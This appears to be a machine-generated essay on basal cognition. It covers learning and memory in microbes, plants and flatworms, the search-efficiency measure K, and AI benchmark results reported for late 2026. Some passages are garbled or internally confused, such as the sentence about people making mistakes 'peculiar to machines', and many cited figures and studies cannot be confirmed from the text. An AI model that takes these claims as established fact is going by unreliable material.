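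The slime mould can find the shortest route without measuring or comparing the routes. Under the same pressure, more fluid flows through a short tube than through a long one of the same width. In a mathematical model that Nakagaki's group published later, tubes with a strong flow widen and those with a weak flow shrink. The wider tubes then carry even more of the flow, until only the shortest route is left. The slime mould solves a problem that would take a person some effort, but it hasn't learned anything about mazes and would not solve the next one faster.

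*Physarum* can also use an external record of where it has been. It deposits slime as it moves and tends to avoid places that already have some. In 2012 Chris Reid and colleagues put slime moulds behind a U-shaped barrier with food on the other side. On clean ground, 96 per cent reached the food within five days. When the researchers had covered the whole surface with slime beforehand, so that the trail no longer showed where a mould had been, only 33 per cent did.

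Reid's later review, *Thoughts from the forest floor*, describes habituation in the same organism. The slime mould had to cross a bridge containing quinine, a bitter repellent, to reach food. It avoided the quinine at first, but gradually stopped avoiding it over five days. The same happened with caffeine. Slime moulds habituated to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa, which rules out fatigue and a general loss of sensitivity. The habituation also survived when a slime mould fused with a genetically identical one.

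In 2019 Aurèle Boussard and colleagues found a possible mechanism in experiments with a third repellent, salt. Slime moulds absorbed sodium over six days of training, retained it through a month of dormancy, and still tolerated salt afterwards. Making untrained slime moulds absorb sodium for two hours had a similar effect. The team described the absorbed salt as a "circulating memory". Another possible explanation is that salty ground disturbs slime moulds less when they already contain a lot of salt. The test with quinine and caffeine doesn't exclude this, because absorbing one repellent need not affect the response to another. Past exposure changes later behaviour on either description, but the process may have little in common with habituation in *Stentor*.

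### Whether Paramecium learned about a wire

Habituation involves a single stimulus, whereas in associative learning an organism learns that one thing goes with another. Ivan Pavlov's dogs, for example, began to salivate at a signal that had repeatedly come before food. This kind of learning matters to basal cognition because it lets an organism use a cue that meant nothing to it at birth.

In 1952 the psychologist Beatrice Gelber asked whether *Paramecium aurelia*, which eats bacteria, could learn to approach a wire. Gershman and colleagues describe how she lowered a wire into a drop of fluid containing the cells for 15 seconds at a time, coating it with bacteria on every third trial. When she then tested the cells with a clean wire, more of them clung to it than before training, and more than in an untrained group. A group exposed only to the clean wire showed no change, so familiarity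 with the wire could not explain the result.

Gelber later found that cells kept the response for three hours after training with long gaps between trials, but not after training with short gaps. Animals also tend to remember better after spaced training. In other experiments the response lasted up to 12 hours, long enough for the cells to divide several times. The response disappeared when she tested the cells in the dark, which suggested that they detected the wire by light.

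Her critics thought the water had changed rather than the cells. Donald Jensen argued that bacteria came off the wire and stayed nearby, so the cells gathered there to eat them. Gelber answered that she routinely stirred the fluid between trials, and that Jensen had used far higher concentrations of bacteria than her. In 1958 Martin Katz and William Deterline reproduced her main result, but the response disappeared when they stirred the fluid vigorously just before a final test.

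Gershman and colleagues suggest that stirring could instead have weakened the association, by spreading bacteria everywhere so that the wire no longer predicted food. Animals do stop responding to a signal if food is just as common without it, but this usually takes repeated experience, whereas a single stirring was enough here. Gershman and colleagues also cite the psychologist James McConnell's remark that even a well-trained rat might not run its maze if someone had just shaken it. This is a fair criticism of the stirring test, but it doesn't show that the cells learned, and Gelber's result remains unexplained.

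*Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium* gives more weight to another of Katz and Deterline's findings, that Gelber's effect also appeared when they ran the whole experiment in the dark. If so, the cells didn't need to see the wire. They might still have recognised it by touch, but bacteria left in the water are at least as good an explanation. Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber "convincingly demonstrated" conditioning, which seems too strong. She had good controls for the wire, but she trained and tested the cells in the same fluid, so it is hard to tell whether the effect came from a change in the cells or in the fluid. Moving washed cells to fresh fluid before the test would separate the two explanations.

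In a 1979 experiment that used no bacteria, Todd Hennessey and colleagues paired a vibration with an electric shock, and *Paramecium* came to avoid the vibration. The shocks might have made the cells react more strongly to any stimulus, an effect called pseudo-conditioning. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* says that the experiment did not rule this out. But according to Gershman and colleagues, the cells did not learn when the vibrations and shocks came at unrelated times, which is the standard test for pseudo-conditioning. If they are right, this is better evidence than Gelber's, although conditioning experiments with shock or heat in *Paramecium* have given inconsistent results overall.

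### Amoebae, and Stentor again

*Amoeba proteus* normally crawls towards the negative side of an electric field. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) put an attractive chemical on the positive side while the field was on. Many of the amoebae that crawled towards the chemical later went to the positive side when only the field was present, and kept doing so for 44 minutes on average. *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* extends the work to more than 2,000 cells of three species.

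The number of cells makes chance an unlikely explanation, but both reports come from the same group, so independent laboratories would need to repeat the result. The amoebae may also have retained a general change in their crawling machinery rather than a link between the field and the chemical. Excluding this would require showing that exposure to the field and the chemical separately doesn't have the same effect.

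Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* reports an experiment on *Stentor* by Samuel Gershman and colleagues. They gave cells a weak tap, which caused only a modest response, then a strong tap one second later, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. Over about the first ten pairs, the cells came to contract at the weak tap, but this response faded as the pairs continued. Gershman said he was surprised because there had been no earlier evidence of associative learning in this organism.

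The rise would be expected if the cells had learned that the weak tap predicts the strong one, and habituation to both taps could explain the later decline. But strong taps could also make a cell temporarily more sensitive to any tap. The important comparison is therefore with cells that receive the same numbers of weak and strong taps, but timed so that the weak tap doesn't predict the strong one. *Stentor* suits this test because experimenters can control the taps precisely and don't leave food in the water.

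### Peas in a maze

In *Learning by Association in Plants* (2016), Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues reported associative learning in garden peas. Each seedling grew up a tube that split into two arms, like a Y. For three days, a fan blew from one arm before a light came on, either always in the same arm as the fan or always in the opposite one. On the day each seedling had to grow into one of the arms, only the fan was on. Between 60 and 70 per cent of the trained seedlings grew towards the arm where the fan's position predicted light. The fan did not affect which way untrained seedlings grew.

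Kasey Markel tried to repeat this in 2020 with more plants, and scored the results without knowing which treatment each plant had received. He found no effect, and published the result in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*. In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020), Gagliano and colleagues welcomed the attempt but replied that his protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning.

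They could be right, since a plant can't learn that a fan predicts light if the light doesn't guide its growth. But even if the replication's protocol was flawed, the original claim still rests on only one set of experiments. According to *Debunking a myth*, a review by Adelman found both positive and negative results on associative learning in plants, mostly from the 1960s, and nobody had replicated any of the positive ones. For now it is more reasonable to think that peas haven't shown this ability.

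### The case against associative learning without neurons

The most important critical review, *Where Association Ends* (Loy, Carnero-Sierra and colleagues, 2021), compared experiments on invertebrates, plants and single-celled organisms, mainly *Paramecium* and *Physarum*. It found associative learning in a growing number of invertebrate groups, but no adequate evidence of it in single-celled organisms or plants.

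Researchers in their field, the psychology of learning, have spent a century finding out how an animal can appear to have made an association when it hasn't. The animal may have become more sensitive to everything, the experimenter may have left a trace of food, or the "neutral" signal may have produced the response from the start. Psychologists therefore compare paired stimuli with the same stimuli unpaired or in random order. Loy and colleagues observe that newer studies of minimal cognition sometimes use Pavlov's methods but seldom draw on this work. The disputes about Gelber's wire and the peas support their criticism, because both concern controls.

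The review doesn't dispute habituation, and the lack of adequate evidence that cells can learn associations doesn't show that they can't. Even animals with brains can fail these tests. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* reports attempts to train two species of flatworm, including a repeat of a famous 1950s experiment that paired light with shock. When the team used weak ultraviolet light as the signal instead, the 18 worms tested showed no increase in response over five blocks of training. If researchers can't reliably condition flatworms, their failures with *Paramecium* are weak evidence that learning associations requires a brain.

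Gershman and colleagues answered this kind of criticism a few months before Loy's review appeared, arguing that sceptics had examined positive results more severely than negative ones. The treatment of Jennings supports their argument. Sims's warning about borrowed stimuli also applies, since a microbe may never have needed to connect the events that an experimenter chooses. It is still unresolved whether methods developed for animals suit microorganisms, according to McGivernLab's *Events* page, which announces a November 2026 workshop with Loy and Marshall among the speakers.

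Other defenders simply assert the opposite. *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system*, which appeared after Loy's review, says there is "ample evidence" of associative learning in bacteria, protists, fungi and plants. But it cites two reviews older than Loy's and doesn't answer his objections. *Plant intelligence dux* lists learning, memory and even self-awareness among the abilities of single-celled organisms, and cites the *Stentor* experiments as evidence. Those experiments concern habituation and changing responses to irritation, and Loy could accept their results without changing his conclusion.

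The review's conclusion therefore still holds for *Paramecium*, *Physarum* and plants. The experiments on amoebae and the paired-tap experiments on *Stentor* are the best reasons to think it may eventually need revising. The basal cognition programme is compatible with either result, but the evidence falls well short of showing that all living things learn by association.

### Spaced learning in human cells, and learning in simulated genes

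Human cells can show one feature of memory without a nervous system, which is a stronger response to spaced signals than to a single continuous one. In 2024 Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues at New York University engineered two lines of cultured cells to produce a light-emitting protein when a gene involved in memory became active. One line came from a kidney and the other from a tumour of nerve tissue. The team exposed the cells to chemicals that imitate the signals a nerve cell receives during learning, either in four three-minute pulses with ten-minute gaps or in a single twelve-minute pulse. The spaced pulses activated the gene more strongly and for longer. When the team blocked either of two proteins that animals need for long-term memory, the advantage of spacing disappeared.

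The living cells in this experiment weren't learning about anything. The researchers treated gene activity as a stand-in for memory, and that activity didn't help the cells cope with a later situation. Still, the result suggests that the benefit of spaced study comes partly from chemistry inside cells, not only from how nerve cells connect.

Other research looks for learning in computer simulations of gene networks. Genes switch one another on and off through the proteins they encode, and biologists describe these networks with equations. In 2021 Surama Biswas and colleagues, including Levin, searched published models for an equivalent of Pavlov's experiment. They looked for three genes: a response gene, one that always activates it (the "food"), and one that initially doesn't (the "bell"). In the simulation they stimulated the "food" and "bell" genes together, then the "bell" alone. In some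 networks, the "bell" now activated the response.

The connections in such a network don't change during training. The joint stimulation moves the whole network from one stable pattern of activity to another, where the "bell" alone triggers the response. A light that comes on only after someone presses two switches together, and then responds to either switch, would pass a similar test. Animals can also learn different associations for different signals, and lose an association when its signal stops predicting anything, so the basic test covers only a small part of conditioning.

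Federico Pigozzi, Adam Goldstein and Levin (2025) used such models to study how training affects a network as a whole. They measured causal emergence, roughly the extent to which the state of the whole predicts its future in ways that the separate parts do not, and found that it tended to increase after conditioning. Levin regards this as a sign that learning makes a system more of a unified agent. However, the measurements were made on mathematical models, and it would take an experiment to show that real cells change in the same way.

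Models are still useful for showing that an ability doesn't require neurons. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* notes that chemical reactions can in principle carry out any computation, including a neural network's. *Engineering Basal Cognition* presents minimal genetic circuits for habituation, its opposite (sensitisation), and the advantage of spaced training. Chemistry therefore doesn't rule out associative learning in single cells. If they don't learn this way, evolution may not have produced the necessary circuits, or the burden of maintaining them may outweigh their benefit to a cell that lives for a few hours.

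### Flatworms that regrow the wrong number of heads

The flatworm experiments concern a kind of memory that affects a body's shape instead of its behaviour. A piece from the middle of a planarian normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. In 2010 Néstor Oviedo, Levin and colleagues treated pieces with a drug that blocks gap junctions, the small channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical and chemical signals. Some pieces grew a head at each end. When the researchers cut the two-headed worms in plain water, long after the drug had gone, the pieces again grew two heads.

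In 2017 Fallon Durant and colleagues in Levin's laboratory studied the treated worms that had grown only one head and seemed normal. When they cut these worms again in plain water, about a quarter grew two heads, and a similar proportion did so in further rounds of cutting. A dye that responds to voltage showed that the normal-looking worms had an abnormal electrical pattern before they were cut again. The treatment had not altered their DNA, so something else in their tissues must have carried the change.

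This is good evidence that a brief event can change what a body will build much later. It is less clear that the voltage pattern itself is the memory. Chemical signals also help determine which end of planarian tissue becomes a head, and in 2008 several laboratories produced two-headed worms by interfering with one of those signals, without directly altering the voltage. Levin's group has partly answered this doubt by using a voltage-altering drug to return two-headed worms to the one-headed form. Voltage is therefore at least one cause, but the lasting record may be spread across electrical and chemical processes that maintain each other. The outcome is also partly random, since similar treated worms can grow either one head or two. Most of the evidence comes from one laboratory, and it would be more convincing if others reproduced the results in normal-looking worms.

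### How strong the evidence is

| Capacity | Best evidence | Strength | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term memory in bacteria | Experiments on chemotaxis, with the molecules known | Very strong | Ordinary sensory adaptation, which may be the same thing under another name |
| Longer-lasting memory in bacteria | *E. coli* after feast and famine | Promising but new | Proteins left over from earlier conditions |
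| Habituation in a single cell | *Stentor* and taps, in several laboratories | Strong | Fatigue, which the tests largely exclude |
| Habituation in slime moulds | *Physarum* with quinine, caffeine and salt | Fairly strong | The body absorbs the repellent |
| Choosing between actions | *Stentor roeseli* under irritation; *Physarum* in mazes | Strong for the behaviour, weaker for calling it a decision | Random switching; tubes that widen with flow |
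| Associative learning in single cells | *Paramecium* with shocks; amoebae; paired taps in *Stentor* | Disputed | Greater sensitivity to everything; for Gelber's wire, bacteria left in the water |
| Associative learning in plants | Peas in a Y-shaped maze | Weak, after a failed replication | Chance, or uncontrolled influences on growth |
| Benefit of spaced training | Cultured human cells | Good for gene activity | Signalling chemistry that needs time to reset |
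| Conditioning in gene networks | Computer models only | Shows that it is possible | A switch between stable states |
| Memory for body shape | Flatworms that regrow two heads | Strong that the change lasts, moderate that voltage stores it | Chemical signals that mark head and tail |

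## Whether one scale can measure intelligence from cells to machines

The experiments on learning mostly compare trained organisms with untrained ones of the same species, so they don't show whether a slime mould is more capable than *Stentor*, or how either compares with a language model. In 2025 Chis-Ciure and Levin proposed a measure that could in principle cover all three. They treat intelligence as efficiency in searching for solutions, and calculate values for an amoeba and a flatworm.

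### Searching a problem space

The proposal builds on Newell and Simon, who noticed that most interesting problems have far too many possible solutions to try one by one. In 1976 they wrote that the task of intelligence is "to avert the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". For example, a thief who blindly tries combinations on a six-digit safe may need a million attempts, but one who can hear a click whenever a single digit is right needs at most 60, ten for each digit.

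Chis-Ciure and Levin describe a problem by five things, which together they call a problem space.

| Part | What it is | Amoeba | Flatworm |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | The conditions the system can be in | Which of about 500 patches of its outer layer are active | Where the different cell types and voltages are in the body |
| Moves | Steps from one state to another, each with a cost | Pushing out a bulge, about every 15 seconds | Cells dividing, migrating or changing type |
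| Constraints | Moves that are physically impossible | Bulges that would tear the outer layer | Growth that breaks the rules for which end becomes a head |
| Evaluation | How good a state is for the system | Energy spent on moving | How far the body is from its target shape |
| Horizon | How many steps ahead the system looks | One step of 0.3 seconds | About 22,000 steps of one second |

They admit that the horizons are educated guesses. The flatworm's horizon is based on a stage of about six hours that its stem cells go through before they divide, but a six-hour delay is not obviously the same as looking six hours ahead.

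The measure itself is search efficiency:

*K* = log₁₀(*B* / *A*)

*B* is the average time, energy or number of moves needed to reach the goal by moving at random, and *A* is the average needed when the system uses its own method. Both must use the same measure. A system that does no better than chance has a *K* of 0, and each further unit means its search is ten times more efficient. The thief who hears the clicks has a *K* of about 4. If a task has independent stages, their *K* values add up because the gains in efficiency multiply.

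The random search has to obey the same constraints as the system and use the same resources for each step. Otherwise, anything could be made to look intelligent by comparing it with a search that was bound to do badly.

### An amoeba following a chemical

The amoeba is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, which crawls towards higher concentrations of a chemical called cyclic AMP. Suppose it has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. A cell that wanders at random, like a diffusing molecule, takes roughly *L*²/*D* to get a distance *L* from its start. The diffusion rate *D* is between 30 and 40 square micrometres a minute for amoebae with no chemical to follow, so the random walk takes between 250 and 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that an amoeba following the chemical takes about 100 seconds. That is 150 to 200 times faster, which gives a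 *K* between 2.18 and 2.30.

Because *K* is a logarithm, moderate errors don't change it much. Some physicists would use *L*²/2*D* for the random walk's time, which lowers *K* to about 1.9 or 2.0. The amoeba's own travel time may be a larger source of error. A hundred seconds implies a speed of 60 micrometres a minute, but these cells usually crawl at about 10. At that speed the trip takes ten minutes and *K* is about 1.5.

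The distance matters more. An amoeba moving at speed *v* takes a time of *L*/*v*, so the ratio of the two times is *vL*/*D*. Physicists call this ratio the Péclet number and use it to compare steady movement with random spreading. The ratio is proportional to *L*, so an amoeba that followed the same chemical for a millimetre instead of a tenth of a millimetre would have a *K* one unit higher, even though it behaved in the same way.

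The calculation also uses a different problem space from the one in the table. The table's states are patches of the cell's outer layer, but the random walk is through positions in a dish. A random walker that has gone 100 micrometres in an open dish has probably gone in the wrong direction. Finding one particular spot would take longer, by an amount that depends on the size of the dish. The published figure for the amoeba may therefore be too low in this respect, but a corrected figure would rise with the size of the dish even though the amoeba would be no more intelligent.

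### A flatworm that grows a barium-resistant head

The second example comes from a 2019 experiment in Levin's laboratory by Maya Emmons-Bell and colleagues. They kept the flatworm *Dugesia japonica* in a weak solution of barium chloride. Barium blocks the channels that let potassium through cell membranes, and within three days about 83 per cent of the worms had lost their heads. After about 15 days new tissue appeared at the wound, and by day 37 the worms had normal-looking heads that tolerated barium. The tolerance was not a genetic mutation, because worms with new heads that spent 30 days in fresh water lost their heads again within a day of returning to barium.

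The team compared gene activity in the new heads with that in ordinary ones. Activity had either increased or decreased in about 2,700 of 138,026 known gene sequences, or 1.98 per cent. Flatworms have probably not encountered barium often enough to evolve a specific defence against it, so it is unclear how their cells found a suitable set of changes.

Chis-Ciure and Levin answer it with a calculation:

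1. Assume that tolerance requires changing one particular set of ten genes out of the 2,700. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ sets of ten.
2. A headless worm has roughly 100,000 stem cells. Assume that each tries a new set every time it divides, about every 30 hours.
3. Trying every set once then takes 5.6 × 10²² rounds, or about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. That is more than ten billion times the age of the universe.
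4. The worm took 37 days, about 3.2 million seconds. Dividing one time by the other gives roughly 2 × 10²¹, so *K* is about 21.

They call this conservative because more than ten genes may have to change, but almost all of the result comes from the first step. The next table repeats their calculation with other assumptions. The fourth row is from their article, and the other rows are new calculations.

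| What the blind search has to find | Time it takes | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Two genes among 2,700 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| Three genes among 2,700 | 110 years | 3.0 |
| Five genes among 2,700 | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| Ten genes among 2,700 (published case) | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21 |
| Ten genes among 132 | 11 million years | 8.0 |
| Ten genes among all 138,026 | 2 × 10³⁷ years | 38 |

If two genes are enough, the worm does about as well as chance. Nobody knows how many are needed, and many of the 2,700 changes could be side effects of losing or regrowing its head.

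The figure of 132 comes from a newer experiment by the same laboratory. *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* (Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin, 2026) measured gene activity in individual worms, including some that had regrown from tail pieces in plain water. Regrowth alone changed the activity of 1,853 of about 39,700 genes. Worms that had regrown their heads in barium differed from intact worms in only 132. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because the earlier one examined heads and the later one whole worms, which would dilute changes confined to the head. Still, the 2019 experiment had no control for regrowth, so 2,700 is a doubtful starting point. The worm's own time hardly matters by comparison, since the later experiment collected regrown worms after 16 to 23 days, which would add less than half a unit to *K*.

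The calculation also assumes that exactly one set of genes works and that getting nine of the ten right doesn't help. If one set in a billion worked, a blind search would take about 34 years and *K* would be 2.5. If each correct change made a cell slightly healthier, the worm could find the changes one at a time, like the thief who hears the clicks. With 100,000 cells, it could try all 2,700 genes in one round of division, keep the best change and go on to the next. Ten rounds would take less than two weeks, provided the worm could tell which cells had improved and spread the change to the others.

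The flatworms may not have searched much anyway. Many cells respond to a disturbed voltage by making more of some ion channels and fewer of others. A flatworm's cells have had disturbed voltages before, though barium may be new to them. If they inherited a response of this sort, it would lead them quickly to roughly the right genes. Kapsetaki and colleagues found some support for this. Ten of their twelve barium-treated worms had settled on one pattern of gene activity and the other two on a second. The team says the data don't fit a large number of possible solutions that each worm could find for itself. Worms kept alone also ended up with nearly the same pattern as worms kept in groups of 30.

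Levin could reply that an inherited response is what makes the worm efficient, and that it doesn't matter where a good search method comes from. But by that standard, a system that already has the answer scores highest. *K* then measures how well evolution prepared an organism as much as how well the organism copes with something new.

### A sinking bead

This original calculation uses textbook formulas to test the measure on a lifeless object. A silica bead one micrometre across and twice as dense as water is placed in water at 20 °C. If only the random jostling of water molecules moved it, the bead would take about 23,000 seconds to get 100 micrometres from its starting point. But it also sinks, falling 100 micrometres in about 180 seconds. If reaching the bottom of the dish counts as its goal, the bead gets there about 130 times faster than it would by a random walk, so its *K* is about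 2.1.

This is almost the amoeba's score. A bead twice as wide sinks four times as fast and spreads half as quickly, so its *K* is about 3.0, well above the amoeba's.

Chis-Ciure and Levin would probably answer that the bead has no other way of reaching the bottom. They follow William James in requiring more than one way to the same goal, and their own definition adds that the system must reach it despite unforeseen obstacles. If a shelf is in the way, the bead lands on it and stays there. *Dictyostelium* cells handle obstacles better than the bead. In 2020 Luke Tweedy and colleagues showed that the cells can get through small mazes by breaking down the attractant around them and following the gradient this creates.

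The reply is good, but it adds a criterion that isn't in the formula. *K* compares two costs, and neither measures whether the system could have reached its goal in another way. One could fix this by measuring *K* many times, with a different obstacle each time, to see whether it stays high. The bead's score would drop sharply once the shelf was added. But someone would still have to choose the obstacles, and that choice would determine the result at least as much as the formula does.

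A second reply is that the random walk should include gravity, since gravity is one of the constraints. The bead would then do no better than chance. But the amoeba's receptors and crawling machinery are also physical, and the random walk leaves out their response to the chemical. Treating the two cases differently requires deciding beforehand that steering belongs to the amoeba, whereas gravity merely acts on the bead. That is reasonable, but it means we can't use *K* to determine which things are agents.

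### What search efficiency can compare

Chis-Ciure and Levin hope to put amoebae, flatworms and the vertebrate brain on one axis. Their *K* values of 2 for the amoeba and 21 for the flatworm don't show that a flatworm is 10¹⁹ times as intelligent, because the amoeba's value is for crossing a dish and the flatworm's is for sets of genes. They say that *K* has no meaning apart from a particular problem space. For a piece of brain with 10,000 nerve cells, a random search could cover connection strengths, rates of firing or whole sequences of impulses, and each choice would give a different *K*. They think the measure is useful partly because researchers have to state such choices openly. Researchers do have to state them, and the flatworm calculation is much easier to criticise than a general claim that flatworms are intelligent.

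The measure works best when two systems face the same problem. The difference between their *K* values is then the logarithm of the ratio of the resources they use, because the resources used by the random search cancel out. A biologist could compare normal amoebae with mutant ones this way, or with a program that steers a simulated amoeba. But the biologist could also make these comparisons without *K*, by checking which system reaches the goal sooner. The random search affects the comparison only when the problems are different, and then it accounts for nearly all of the difference in *K*.

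The distortion can be large when *K* is applied to machines. A pocket calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers at the first attempt, while someone guessing 20-digit answers at random would need about 10²⁰ attempts. The calculator's *K* is therefore about 20, close to the flatworm's. If a language model chooses each piece of a word from 50,000 possibilities, there are about 10²³⁵⁰ different pages of 500 pieces, so producing one particular page gives a *K* of more than 2,000. A program that printed a stored copy of the page would get the same score as a model that composed it.

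For AI, it is therefore more useful to look at what systems can do when nobody has supplied the answer and how well they cope when the details change.

### What AI systems could do in late 2026

Research mathematics meets the first condition, because nobody can copy a proof that doesn't exist yet. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites two results from that year. OpenAI made progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, and a computer has checked that work step by step. Alpöge reported a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and implies the original hypothesis of 1859. The formalisation is in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

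METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a broader measure called the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and work out how long a task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The length is the time a person needs, and the model may be much faster. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

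A time horizon needs no imaginary random search, which is an advantage over *K*. But it depends on tasks that people can do, so it can't be extended to amoebae. A model with a horizon of 27 hours also isn't necessarily 27 times as capable as one with a horizon of an hour. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that test scores can usually put models in order but can't say how much better one is than another, because a small increase in score may mean a large increase in ability, or the reverse. For instance, any success rate above zero at making scientific breakthroughs is already transformative. Likewise, each unit of *K* is an equal step in effort saved over random search, but we have no reason to think it is an equal step in intelligence.

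The models are weaker on tasks where answers cannot be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two of METR's tests of judgement. Models designed new tests for AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers improve models by rewarding successful answers, which is much easier in coding and mathematics than in choosing a direction for research.

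Controlling a body is another kind of test, closer to what organisms do. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) describes an experiment in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and programs it had written. It then made ten attempts at the task in new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

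GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. But no model put any laundry in the washing machine and left it there, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack. The successes fit James's description fairly well, since the models reached the same goal in changed surroundings. They also show a form of learning without any change in connection strengths, because the models carried over from practice only what they had written down.

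### People and models find different things hard

*Humanity's First Exam* looks for AI models' failures instead of their successes. Kelly and colleagues wrote questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and kept only those that at least one of several models got wrong at least once. The final 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants.

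The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter score requires a model to answer each of the four questions in a family correctly four times. On that score the same five averaged 85.8 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 per cent.

Scores inevitably drop somewhat when one mistake in 16 attempts counts as a failure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, it would have passed a family only about 70 per cent of the time. It did much better because most of its errors were on the same few questions. In the average model, about half of the shortfall comes from questions it always gets wrong and half from answers that vary between attempts.

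People did less well against the models than the title suggests. Four people tried each original question, and on the questions that reached the final test, individuals were right 90.8 per cent of the time, which is below the best models' score for a single try. Each person answered each question only once, so the experiment doesn't show how consistent people would be over 16 attempts.

It does show that people and models make different mistakes. Errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. Extra time to reason helped little with these. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent in vision.

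Across 19 types of question, those that people found harder tended to be easier for models (correlation −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and they found counting objects easy, although it was among the models' weakest types. This partly reflects selection, because Kelly and colleagues had looked for questions that make models fail. They also compared people and models on somewhat different sets of questions. The order of difficulty is still informative, because even among the final questions, those that all four people answered correctly were no easier for the models than those that one person had missed.

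*HumanSightBench* (2026) found similar gaps with a larger set of visual questions. Eight models tried each of 2,876 questions three times, and all eight failed 461 questions (16 per cent) on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, added later, ranked first in 11 of the 21 visual abilities but behind Qwen-3.8-Max, a Chinese model, at perceiving colour.

### Whether an uneven profile is a difference in kind

AI models do better than people at some tasks that require intelligence and worse at others, and models differ from one another in the same way. If intelligence were a single quantity, the more intelligent of two systems would do better at all of these tasks. So there is no single answer to whether a model is more intelligent than a person, just as there is none to whether a decathlete is a better athlete than a marathon runner.

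Uneven abilities alone do not show that AI is a different kind of thing, because living things have them too. Scrub jays remember where they hid thousands of seeds but can't do long division, and people who are good at mathematics may be poor at recognising faces. We explain such differences by different histories and needs, and do not conclude that the jay or the person lacks intelligence.

The reversed order of difficulty is better evidence of a difference, because it suggests that people and models reach their answers by different processes. A person sees how many mugs are on a table with almost no effort but has to concentrate to follow a chain of deductions. The opposite seems true of language models. This fits how each developed. Our ancestors relied on sight for hundreds of millions of years before anyone wrote down an argument, while models learned mainly from writing.

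But a different process may still do the same kind of job, and the unevenness may not last. GPT-6.2 Astra had a strict score of about 90 per cent in both vision and spatial questions, 89 per cent in reasoning and language, and 98 per cent in mathematics. It scored 8 points lower on questions with pictures than on those without, compared with a gap of 46 points for Claude Fable 5.1. Anyone who infers a difference in kind from uneven results is relying on a gap that the next model could narrow. If AI differs in kind from living intelligence, the reason is more likely to be something that a better score can't change.

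People also make some mistakes that seem peculiar to machines. In 8 per cent of their wrong answers, the models answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail or false assumption. When people had to answer a question about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty.

### Why performance settles intelligence sooner than cognition

If intelligence is competence at solving problems, regardless of what solves them, then performance is direct evidence of intelligence. By this definition, the best current AI systems are intelligent. They prove theorems that nobody had proved before, finish work that takes a skilled person more than a day, and carry out some physical tasks in rooms they haven't seen before. Their failures show how much intelligence they have and in which areas, as failures do for people and animals. A narrower definition could also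 require learning from few examples or having goals of one's own, but disagreement over those requirements is about the definition rather than what the systems can do.

Cognition is different because its main definitions require more than performance. Hayles asks whether a system interprets information flexibly, and by that standard these results count in favour of AI. Adams would ask what the model's internal states represent, and a test score is only indirect evidence of that. For Thompson and Dodig-Crnkovic, a system must also maintain itself, so even a perfect score would be irrelevant.

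Chis-Ciure and Levin would like *K* to bridge this gap. They accept that it is not automatically the same as cognition in Adams's demanding sense, but they ask what cognition could be if not what they have measured. They conclude that the mark of the cognitive is best sought in how efficiently "living systems" search. Nothing in the formula refers to life, however, and without the word "living" the pocket calculator qualifies about as well as the flatworm. If they keep the word, a high *K* is not enough to make a system cognitive, and they still have to explain what being alive adds.

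## Whether cognition needs a self-maintaining system, and whether a machine could be one

Cognition could depend on any of several features of living things, which normally use energy to persist, make their own parts, have a boundary, can break down, and reproduce with variation. A bacterium has all these features, so studying bacteria can't show which ones matter to cognition. It is more informative to study systems that have only some of them, such as viruses, which evolve without a metabolism, and robots that can recharge themselves but can't grow.

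### Using energy to persist

Writers who tie mind to metabolism don't always mean the same thing by the word. The philosopher Margaret Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, distinguished three senses:

1. The system depends on energy for its existence. Programs meet this condition, because they stop if someone pulls the plug.
2. The system has its own limited supply of energy, which it spends on its activities.
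3. The system uses energy and matter to build and maintain its own body. This is what biologists mean by metabolism.

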